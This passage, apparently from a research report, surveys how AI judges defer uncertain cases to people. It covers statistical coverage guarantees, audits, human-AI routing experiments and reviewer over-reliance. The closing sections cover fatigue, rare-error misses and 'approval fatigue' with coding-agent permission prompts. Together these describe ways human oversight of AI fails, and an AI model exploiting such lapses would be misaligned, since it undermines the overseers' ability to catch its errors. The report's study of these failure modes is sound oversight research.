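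A judge can also meet its target by keeping almost no cases. On the difficult pairs in JudgeBench, a small Qwen model under SCOPE kept 2.3% of cases. Mistakes in the calibration labels can also reduce coverage this much. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, the largest judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%, and reversing 10% cut it to 2%. The disagreement rate stayed below the target throughout.

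### Choosing among more than two answers

A judge often has to pick the best of ten or twenty answers. With that many candidates, higher confidence doesn't reliably mean a lower risk of disagreement, according to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. The judge's probabilities must add up to 1, so each candidate tends to get less as the number of candidates grows. A judge might give a clear favourite only 0.30 because the rest is spread over nine weak rivals, yet give 0.45 to an answer that barely beats a rival on 0.43.

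The researchers checked how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement with people than a looser one. When a large Qwen model judged summaries, this happened for 14% of threshold pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty. A random order would give about 50%.

Their repair has two stages. The first uses the calibration set to find how high the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. If that answer was in the top three in at least 90% of cases (with a small correction for sample size), the judge shortlists its top three answers for every new case. The second stage measures confidence by the gap between the judge's pick and its closest rival on the shortlist, and sets a threshold with the same kind of test as before. If the shortlist contains the preferred answer 90% of the time, and the pick is right in 90% of the kept cases where it does, the overall agreement is at least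 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the preferred answer more often when the judge is confident, which the researchers' data supported.

With ten candidates and a target of 81%, the strongest judge kept 64% to 72% of cases across four datasets and met the target in 95% to 97% of runs. The corresponding one-stage method kept 50% to 58% and met the target in 72% to 79%.

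The repaired link between confidence and risk does not seem to fully explain these results, for two reasons. First, stopping at the first failed threshold should protect the guarantee even when the link is broken, because the test would stop early and keep fewer cases. The one-stage method's many failures may therefore be partly due to how the researchers implemented it. Second, on summaries the two-stage judge kept 70% of cases and agreed with people on 89% of those, which is 62% of all cases. The same judge agreed with people on only 58% when it chose among all ten answers and kept every case. Choosing which cases to keep cannot add correct verdicts, so the shortlist must also have improved the judge's choices.

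### Searching the web before asking people

Some low-confidence cases need a fact that the judge lacks. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) built a judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web, reads extracts from the top three results and judges again, using a second confidence threshold. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for a person, although the researchers did not implement the human review.

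The search greatly increased coverage on hard questions. With an error target of 20%, one 8-billion-parameter judge's coverage rose from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence raised coverage on HotpotQA only to 7%. The search also made the judge less confident on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the sources disagreed or were only partly relevant.

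The guarantee behind the 82% coverage is weaker than it looks. The researchers tried every combination of the two thresholds on the calibration set and chose the passing pair with the highest coverage, which made it more likely that the chosen pair passed by luck. A strict correction for this search cut coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is too severe, because neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same cases, and average error rates stayed below the target without it. But the researchers could strictly guarantee only the lower coverage figures. The labels also came from another AI model, which compared each answer with reference answers.

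A web search can replace a human reviewer when the difficulty is a missing fact, but it is unlikely to settle a contested case.

### What the guarantee does not cover

All these guarantees concern an average over cases like those in the calibration set. In the invented table above, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 60 pairs with seven disagreements, a rate of 12%. That exceeds the 10% target, but the overall average still meets it because the more confident verdicts have a lower disagreement rate. Chow's rule with a 10% limit would defer cases with a 12% risk, because the limit applies to each case separately.

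A subgroup's error rate can be much higher than the average. If a group makes up a share p of the kept cases, its error rate can be as high as α / p, as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out for a related problem. With a target α of 10%, a group that makes up a fifth of the kept cases could have an error rate of 50% if the judge made no errors elsewhere. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups.

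Separate thresholds for each group can fix this, but on one set of science questions, Salem and colleagues' version cut coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. This approach also needs enough labels in every group. Even a group with no errors needs 22 kept cases to pass a 10% error target with δ at 0.1, and 38 if the guarantee must hold for five groups at once.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs change. For language models that extract information or answer questions, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds missed their target in 15 of 25 settings where the data drifted over time, and in 14 of 16 runs where the researchers calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. A method that kept adjusting itself missed in only one of the 25 drift settings, but did no better than fixed thresholds when the dataset changed. Saeed,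 Kumar and colleagues (2026) state in *SHIFT-JEV* that no guarantee is possible for unseen changes. Their method, tested on small models that choose from fixed options as JEV does, exceeded a 10% target in three to five of 27 tests.

Milder changes may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, more than 90% of runs still met the target. But a company can't tell in advance which kind of change it will face.

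Finally, the guarantee covers agreement with the labels, even if the labels are wrong. *CS-WCP* (2026) warns that a related guarantee does not show that a judge is unbiased or fit to decide alone. If most labellers wrongly call a dialect offensive, a judge that makes the same mistake will still meet the guarantee.

### Auditing the kept cases

A judge that meets a 90% target on 557,000 kept cases may still be wrong on more than 55,000 of them. Random audits of kept cases can measure how common these confident errors are, even as the inputs change.

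The simplest case is an audit that finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n random audits are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% certainty:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

Finding no errors in 1,000 audits therefore bounds the error rate at about 0.3%, which would still allow roughly 1,700 errors among 557,000 cases. Finding one error raises the bound to about 0.5%, and finding five raises it to about 1%. Salem and colleagues note that, by the same arithmetic, their own result of no violations in 500 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%.

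If the bound from recent audits exceeds the target, the company can raise the threshold. People's verdicts on the deferred cases can show that the threshold is too strict, which audits of kept cases cannot. The audit labels and these verdicts can together serve as a new calibration set.

A clean overall audit can miss a high error rate in a small group. A group that makes up 2% of kept cases supplies only about 20 of 1,000 audits, and finding no errors in those 20 is consistent with a true error rate of up to 14%. To bound a group's error rate at 1%, a company has to audit about 300 cases from that group. Audits can also miss sudden changes. A company that spreads 1,000 audits over a year examines about 20 cases a week, so if the error rate suddenly jumped to 5%, there would be a 36% chance that the first week's audits found no errors.

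The arithmetic assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 1,000 audits bounds the error rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

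## Experiments on whether humans do better on the cases handed to them

The statistical guarantees cover the verdicts an AI judge keeps. Deferral improves the other verdicts only if people judge those cases better than the AI would, and the cases are often hard for people too. Many studies of deferral don't test this because they use simulated reviewers or stop once the case is handed over. A few experiments have given the deferred cases to real people and scored people and AI against the same answers.

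### Fact-checking the sentences an AI was unsure about

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested deferral in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, which they had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted runs. The AI's answer was the majority verdict of the remaining runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. The answer key was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

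The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They worked alone and without AI help. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average, and a single rater was right 75.1% of the time.

| Sentences | AI | Majority of raters |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 (worked out from the rows above) | about 92% | about 82% |

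Replacing the AI entirely with people would have lowered overall accuracy, but giving people only the 280 uncertain sentences raised it from 87.7% to 89.3%. On those sentences, people's accuracy fell by about 11 points and the AI's by about 32.

The gain took a lot of work, with roughly 1,540 ratings producing about 30 more correct verdicts, or about two hours per extra correct verdict at the raters' average pace. The 89.3% figure is also a little inflated, because Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that one choice.

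The panel helped less than simple voting theory would predict. If errors were independent, a majority of five equally accurate raters would be right about 90% of the time, a gain of nearly 15 points, but the actual gain was 5.5 points. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority, which would make the actual gain 9.6 points. A likely reason for the raters' shared mistakes is that some sentences are hard for nearly everyone, perhaps because the same misleading page comes up in everyone's search. Conversation can't explain these mistakes, since the raters never spoke to each other.

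### Opportunity and risk

Rishub Jain also led a later, much broader project, with less encouraging results. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 Prolific raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a chatbot was lying, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers picked datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct. Three people rated each item separately, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

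Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of items on which the people are right and the AI is wrong, so deferring would correct an error. They define risk as the share on which the people are wrong and the AI is right, so deferring would create an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI, 1,000 typical items would divide as follows.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 (opportunity) |
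| People wrong | 155 (risk) | 220 |

Sonnet alone is right on 65.3% of items and the people on 62.5%. A perfect router, which picks the right side whenever either side is right, would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. The accuracy of a real router is

accuracy of the AI + share of items where it defers and gains − share of items where it defers and loses.

Deferring at random on half the items would gain 63 or 64 correct answers per 1,000 and lose 77 or 78, so accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. A router that deferred on 60% of the opportunity items and 40% of the risk items would gain 76 and lose 62. Such a router does distinguish the two groups, but it would raise accuracy by only 1.4 points out of a possible 12.7.

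The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. For each combination, they chose the best of the available routing policies after seeing the test results. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

Some of the missed gain from routing was probably never achievable. If two guessers answer a two-way question independently, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, so a perfect router would score 75%. On the dataset of preferred replies, people matched the user's choice 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, while a perfect router would have scored 70.4%. Guessing alone could produce a gain that large. The results on deceptive chatbot messages are similar, at 46.9% for people, 46.6% for Sonnet and 61.5% for a perfect router.

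### Why routing looked good in one study and poor in the other

The results conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. Jain and colleagues compared their combined system with the AI alone, which was also their better single source. The average of −0.3 is measured against whichever source was better on each dataset, which a company may not know in advance. Shi and colleagues also used the AI alone as a baseline. On their 3,163 held-out test items, using a threshold on Sonnet's confidence to send about 10% of items to people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.8%. That difference could be chance, but it implies that people beat Sonnet by 7 or 8 points on the items they received, not far below the 11 points at DeepMind. Routers that also used the people's confidence reached at most 68.0%, but they save no human work because they need a human answer to every item.

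The average also hides large differences between tasks.

| Test items | People | Sonnet | Sonnet with a deferral threshold | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a web search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 83.7% |
| Tasks for a household robot | 84.7% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 88.3% |
| Deceptive chatbot messages | 46.9% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 61.5% |
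| Which reply a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 70.4% |
| Bias and fairness (58 items) | 37.9% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

Essentially all of the net gain comes from the factual and cultural questions, which are also the tasks most like DeepMind's. A company would have done better to ask people about every case in the robot tasks and none in the bias and fairness tasks, but a single threshold fitted across all the datasets allows neither.

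It also matters how well the confidence signal separates the AI's correct answers from its errors. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash 0.68, which is useful but far from perfect. Another signal, the agreement among five sampled answers, missed many confident errors. On unsafe robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong in 39 cases where people were right to refuse. DeepMind's signal, which used up to 50 runs of a model trained for a single task, separated sentences on which the AI was about 92% accurate from ones on which it was 60.5% accurate.

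A router also has to find the cases on which people do better, and these may not be the ones on which the AI is unsure. *HyPAC* (2026), a method for dividing annotation between language models and people, assumes that items on which a model is uncertain are "precisely those that benefit from more capable annotation sources". Shi and colleagues found that this depends on the task. They looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among the cultural questions, only people were right on 33 and only Sonnet was right on 17. Among a set of reasoning problems, only people were right on 11 and only Sonnet was right on 17. Sonnet seems to have been unsure about reasoning problems that were hard for people too.

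People and AI at least make different mistakes. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. This is a good reason to send some cases to people instead of a second model, provided the evaluator can find the right cases.

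### Telling people that the machine has deferred

A company can estimate the benefit of deferral from old human verdicts, but the estimate assumes that people will judge a deferred case as they would any other. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. People had to decide whether each photograph contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

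The experiment used 80 photographs on which an AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI's own prediction was right on half of them. Each of the 198 participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers varied which photographs came with which message.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, though they did not record how long people took. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When the prediction was wrong and participants saw it without the deferral message, they were right only 41.9% of the time, compared with about half the time on the same photographs under the other three conditions.

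Correct AI predictions helped people by 5.1 points, and wrong ones hurt them by 8.7. The researchers attribute the difference to people and the AI tending to find the same cases difficult. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so seeing its prediction changed few of their answers. Where it was wrong, they were often unsure, and unsure people follow advice more readily.

People's average accuracy on a whole collection can be a poor guide to their accuracy on the deferred cases. On the full collection of these photographs, a single volunteer had matched the consensus about 96% of the time, but people in the experiment were far less accurate on the deferred photographs. The comparison is rough because the experiment used different people and deliberately included many AI errors.

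The same kind of message had a different effect on doctors and other clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have any combination of these or none. One group saw all three predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld the predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

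| Decisions on which the AI was likely to be wrong | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI says it defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions. Every clinician in the deferral group had ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Because everyone did the cases without AI first, some of the change could come from the order of the cases.

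Bondi's participants had one question per photograph, which the AI either answered or did not, whereas the clinicians got a partial answer. Human reviewers also get a partial answer when an automated evaluator grades an essay on four of five criteria and defers on the fifth, or when a moderation system clears a post of hate speech but leaves them to decide whether it is harassment.

### Showing reviewers the verdict or only the evidence

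An evaluator has usually done some work on a case before deferring it. Hiding that work from the reviewer seems wasteful, but showing it risks over-reliance, where the reviewer follows the evaluator's verdict when it is wrong and so does worse than without help. Over-reliance matters more after deferral because the evaluator is wrong so often on the cases it defers.

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance, each with its own group of raters, and had another group work without help. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

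| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters a lot when the AI was right and hurt them a lot when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, and were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Two opposing AI arguments, a simple kind of debate, caused no over-reliance but did not help either, perhaps because raters had twice as much text to read. In a separate test, offering to double the hourly pay of raters who were at least 80% accurate did not cure over-reliance on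 the AI's reasoning and verdict.

The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when the raters had no help. But this time people from the earlier rounds could take part, so the raters were more practised. In the first comparison, the quotations had improved a single rater's accuracy by six points. Six points on 15% of the sentences adds only about 0.9 points overall, so practice may well account for much of the rest of the two-point gain.

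A later round supports that reading. By then, a single rater without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. Deferring to practised raters gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% when they were shown the quotations. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered a single rater's accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits a beginner can therefore be useless or harmful to the same person some weeks later, so a company would have to keep testing it.

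Shi and colleagues found the same kind of damage on a wider range of tasks. In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about.

| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| People right overall, without help → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
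| People right where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where that model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

The people had become more like the model, which makes them less useful as a check on it. With Sonnet, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7%, so even a perfect router could reach only about 72% accuracy instead of 78%. A company that watched only overall accuracy would miss this, because it would see little change, or even an improvement with Gemini.

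One item asked which of two replies about music and hormones a user had preferred. The replies were nearly identical, but one ended by asking whether the effects resembled something in a movie the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and all three raters who had no help chose it. Both AI assistants treated the mention of a movie as a mistake, and all six raters who saw their advice chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor the assistants could see the earlier conversation, in which the movie may well have come up.

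Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on preferred replies. On cultural knowledge, Gemini had answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

One weakness of this evidence compared with DeepMind's is that the researchers ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. The assistants also could not search the web, while the benchmark models could on factual questions. That probably helps explain why Sonnet's candidates cut human accuracy on those questions by 26 points. Still, three studies with different tasks and participants all found that wrong AI answers made people more likely to make the same mistakes. Hiding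 the verdict on deferred cases is a sensible default, and showing sources without a conclusion is worth testing.

### Routing the labels that train a model

When developers train a chatbot on preferences between answers, an AI judge can supply most of the labels and people can correct the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led project, studied which labels people should redo.

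Their method doesn't ask the judge for its confidence.

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels to score answers.
3. They rank the pairs by how far the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label. A label that clashes with the general pattern ends up near the bottom.
4. They reverse the labels at the very bottom automatically, and people relabel the pairs just above those.
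5. They train a new reward model on the human labels, which they repeat several times so that the machine's labels don't drown them out, and on the machine labels that look safe. Then they start again from the ranking.

This can catch a confident error if the judge got similar pairs right, but not a mistake the judge makes consistently, because the reward model learns that mistake too. Xu and colleagues guard against the worst case by having people check a few of the best-supported labels.

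On a set of chatbot conversations, the reward model's agreement with human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs. On summaries of online posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled. When people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead, the gain per label was about 16 times smaller on the conversations and 5 times smaller on the summaries. Without repeating human labels and removing doubtful machine labels, accuracy on the conversations after five rounds was 75.8% instead of 87.7%, with the same number of pairs labelled by people.

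In these figures, people are right by definition. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and accuracy meant agreement with more labels of the same kind. This is again Chow's rule with a reviewer who never errs, so the experiment can't show whether people judged the difficult pairs better than GPT-4o did.

As a more independent check, the researchers trained a chatbot on each set of labels and had another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare each chatbot's answers with the original model's.

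| Source of the labels | Wins on conversations | Wins on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels did better than labels from people alone, although every human label came from the same dataset. Xu and colleagues think their method filtered out noisy human labels along with bad machine ones. If so, some of the answers counted as correct in the accuracy figures were wrong. The gaps on the summaries are small, and an AI judge measured them, so its biases may have affected the result.

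### From crowd workers to expert panels

The "panels" in both large rating studies were groups of raters who voted without discussing the cases, and most had no special training. Expert panels that deliberate could do better or worse, and crowd experiments are only partly informative about them.

The accuracy figures generalize least well. The accuracy of DeepMind's raters rose 7.6 points between the first round and the last, more than it had risen with the best form of assistance, so a figure for beginners is a poor guide to how a trained team would do. Because the answer key in that study was the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers, the study assumes that a small expert panel would beat both the crowd and the AI, and cannot test that assumption.

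The results on over-reliance transfer better, since the clinicians made the same kind of mistake within their own profession. In an exploratory comparison, wrong AI predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. Longer training may therefore protect people somewhat. Two wildlife experts also took the Serengeti survey, and both did better when they knew that the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

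The largest gap in these experiments is deliberation, since none of them measured whether discussion does more to correct errors or to spread them. If one of three reviewers finds the source that settles a question, a vote still goes two to one for the wrong answer, while a discussion gives that reviewer a chance to persuade the others. But a reviewer who has seen the evaluator's verdict and relies on it too much might, by speaking first and with confidence, persuade the other two to accept it. Having reviewers vote separately before any discussion would limit that risk and record how divided the panel was at the start.

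Neither training nor discussion will settle every contested case. In the example about music and hormones, the answer key was a single user's preference, and a panel of experts could have discussed the two replies for an hour without predicting it any better.

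## Studies of human reviewers under fatigue and rare errors

Most people in those experiments judged a limited set of cases that researchers had chosen. A moderator or auditor may work for months through a queue that an automated evaluator has filled, and the long hours and the mix of cases can affect their verdicts. Reviewers' attention drifts over a session, and they can also begin to approve cases out of habit. When errors are rare, reviewers may miss a larger share of them, or may begin to see errors in sound verdicts.

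The evaluator's deferral threshold largely determines what share of the verdicts reviewers see are wrong. In the test of the commercial judge JEV, about 32% of verdicts with a confidence below 0.9 were wrong, compared with about 11% of all verdicts and about 2% of those with a confidence of exactly 1, which reviewers would see only in an audit. A cautious company that defers and audits more therefore gives its reviewers longer runs of correct verdicts.

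### The dispute over the parole judges

The best-known evidence that decisions change during a session comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings. Eight experienced judges heard the cases on 50 days (Columbia Business School, *How Extraneous Factors Impact Judicial Decisionmaking*, 2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers cautiously suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

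Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected the same year that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings had told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and those prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. But Glöckner noted in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

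Glöckner also simulated a judge who never tires. In the real hearings, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. The simulated judge grants 36% of requests, works in sessions of about an hour, and does not start a case that won't fit in the time left. That case opens the next session instead. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases that will end in refusal would fit, but only 12% of those that will end in release. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is then

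(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The last rulings in a session are therefore mostly refusals, and the postponed cases raise the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session to about 45%. This share falls steeply during a session even though the judge treats every prisoner correctly.

This account explains only part of the original result. It doesn't explain why the rate of favorable rulings in the real sessions started at 65% even first thing in the morning, when a case left over from the day before would probably have gone to a different panel. The judges also reportedly knew nothing about the next case in advance. When Glöckner simulated judges without such knowledge, the decline shrank to about 15 percentage points, and even that depended on dropping the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

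Two of the original researchers returned to the same setting with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings from 82 days, including those at the ends of sessions. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% to about 30%, roughly half the original decline. It fell for prisoners with and without lawyers, and the researchers found little evidence that judges were aiming for a particular session length. Officials said the prison service had set the order of cases at random.

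A much larger study found a smaller effect. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined 96,318 bail hearings before 41 judges in a large American city. After they adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record and many other factors, release rates fell by about 6 points in the hours before lunch and again in the hours before dinner. But they stayed flat in the sessions after each meal and did not jump when judges came back from eating. In the 39,157 cases where the prosecutor's request was recorded, judges agreed with it about as often late in a session as early.

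A decline in favorable rulings before some breaks is therefore probably real, but it may be modest, and hunger is a poor explanation for it. These studies also measure how often judges said yes, not how often they were right. Meier and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm. They estimate that each extra percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 percentage points, so the additional refusals late in a session would have led to more returns to prison. That estimate assumes that a prisoner's place in the hearing order affected reoffending only through the ruling.

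Late in a shift, people who review an automated evaluator's verdicts probably find it easiest to uphold them. But companies that look for this pattern in their own records could make the mistake Glöckner described. If overturning a verdict takes longer than upholding it, and reviewers avoid opening a long case just before a break, the overturn rate will fall towards the break even if nobody is tired. A company can rule this out by assigning cases in random order and not letting reviewers choose when to start the next one.

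### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect matters in medicine because screening in North America finds only three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports. A radiologist may read about 300 cases for each cancer.

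Many experiments have repeated the result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from other items) from the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may well be lower. The analysis found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

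A higher criterion can make a reviewer miss many more errors, even if the reviewer can still tell good verdicts from bad ones as well as before. Suppose a reviewer checks an evaluator's verdicts with a sensitivity (d′) of 2. With a neutral criterion of 0, the reviewer catches 84% of the errors and wrongly flags 16% of the correct verdicts. If the criterion rises to 0.8, the reviewer catches only 58% of the errors and wrongly flags about 4% of the correct verdicts.

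Some of this shift is sensible. The criterion that minimises the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes is

c = (1 / d′) × ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ],

where d′ is the sensitivity and p is the share of cases that contain an error. If p is 10% and both mistakes cost the same, the best criterion for this reviewer is about 1.1, which means missing 54% of the errors. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0 again. A company that rewards reviewers only for the share of cases they get right therefore encourages them to miss rare errors, whatever those errors cost the company.

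Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a different explanation. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses.

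That would make misses largely a problem of attention, but the evidence is weaker than the number of displays suggests. Each person in the rare-target group saw only 142 targets and was questioned after only about 36 of them. People also had to judge their own attention. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers miss errors because they don't expect any, a company can show them more errors, but bored reviewers may need shorter or more varied work.

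All these experiments used visual searches, so the numbers may not apply to someone checking an AI judge's verdict on an essay. If they did, a company's audits for confident errors would be less reliable, because auditors who expect correct verdicts would miss some of the rare wrong ones.

### When the category stretches

When targets become rare, people can also broaden what they count as a target. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that when blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge innocuous ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect, or told and paid them to resist it.

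The opposite results seem to depend largely on feedback. In a comparison by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), as described by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while people who got no feedback began to count more things as targets. With feedback, people keep hearing that "no" was right, so they come to expect it. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make them doubt their own idea of what counts. In visual search, withholding feedback usually weakens the tendency to miss rare targets but does not reliably reverse it.

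Content moderators rarely learn immediately whether a verdict was right, and deciding whether a post is harassment is more like classifying a dot than searching for a letter. Category stretching may therefore be the greater risk for them. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, which used deferred cases and gave no feedback, fits this pattern. The rarer non-smooth galaxies were, the more often people mislabelled smooth ones as non-smooth.

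The same thing could happen when an evaluator gets better at removing obvious abuse on its own or starts to defer more harmless posts. Real abuse then makes up less of the queue, and reviewers may begin to see abuse in posts they would once have left up. Contested cases are the most vulnerable because they lie near the edge of the category. A majority vote offers little protection if the whole panel has worked through the same queue, since every member's standard may have shifted in the same direction. If the company then trains its evaluator on the panel's verdicts, the evaluator learns the panel's broader definition of abuse.

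### Approval as a habit

People who use AI agents now review large numbers of machine decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turn the prompts off altogether.

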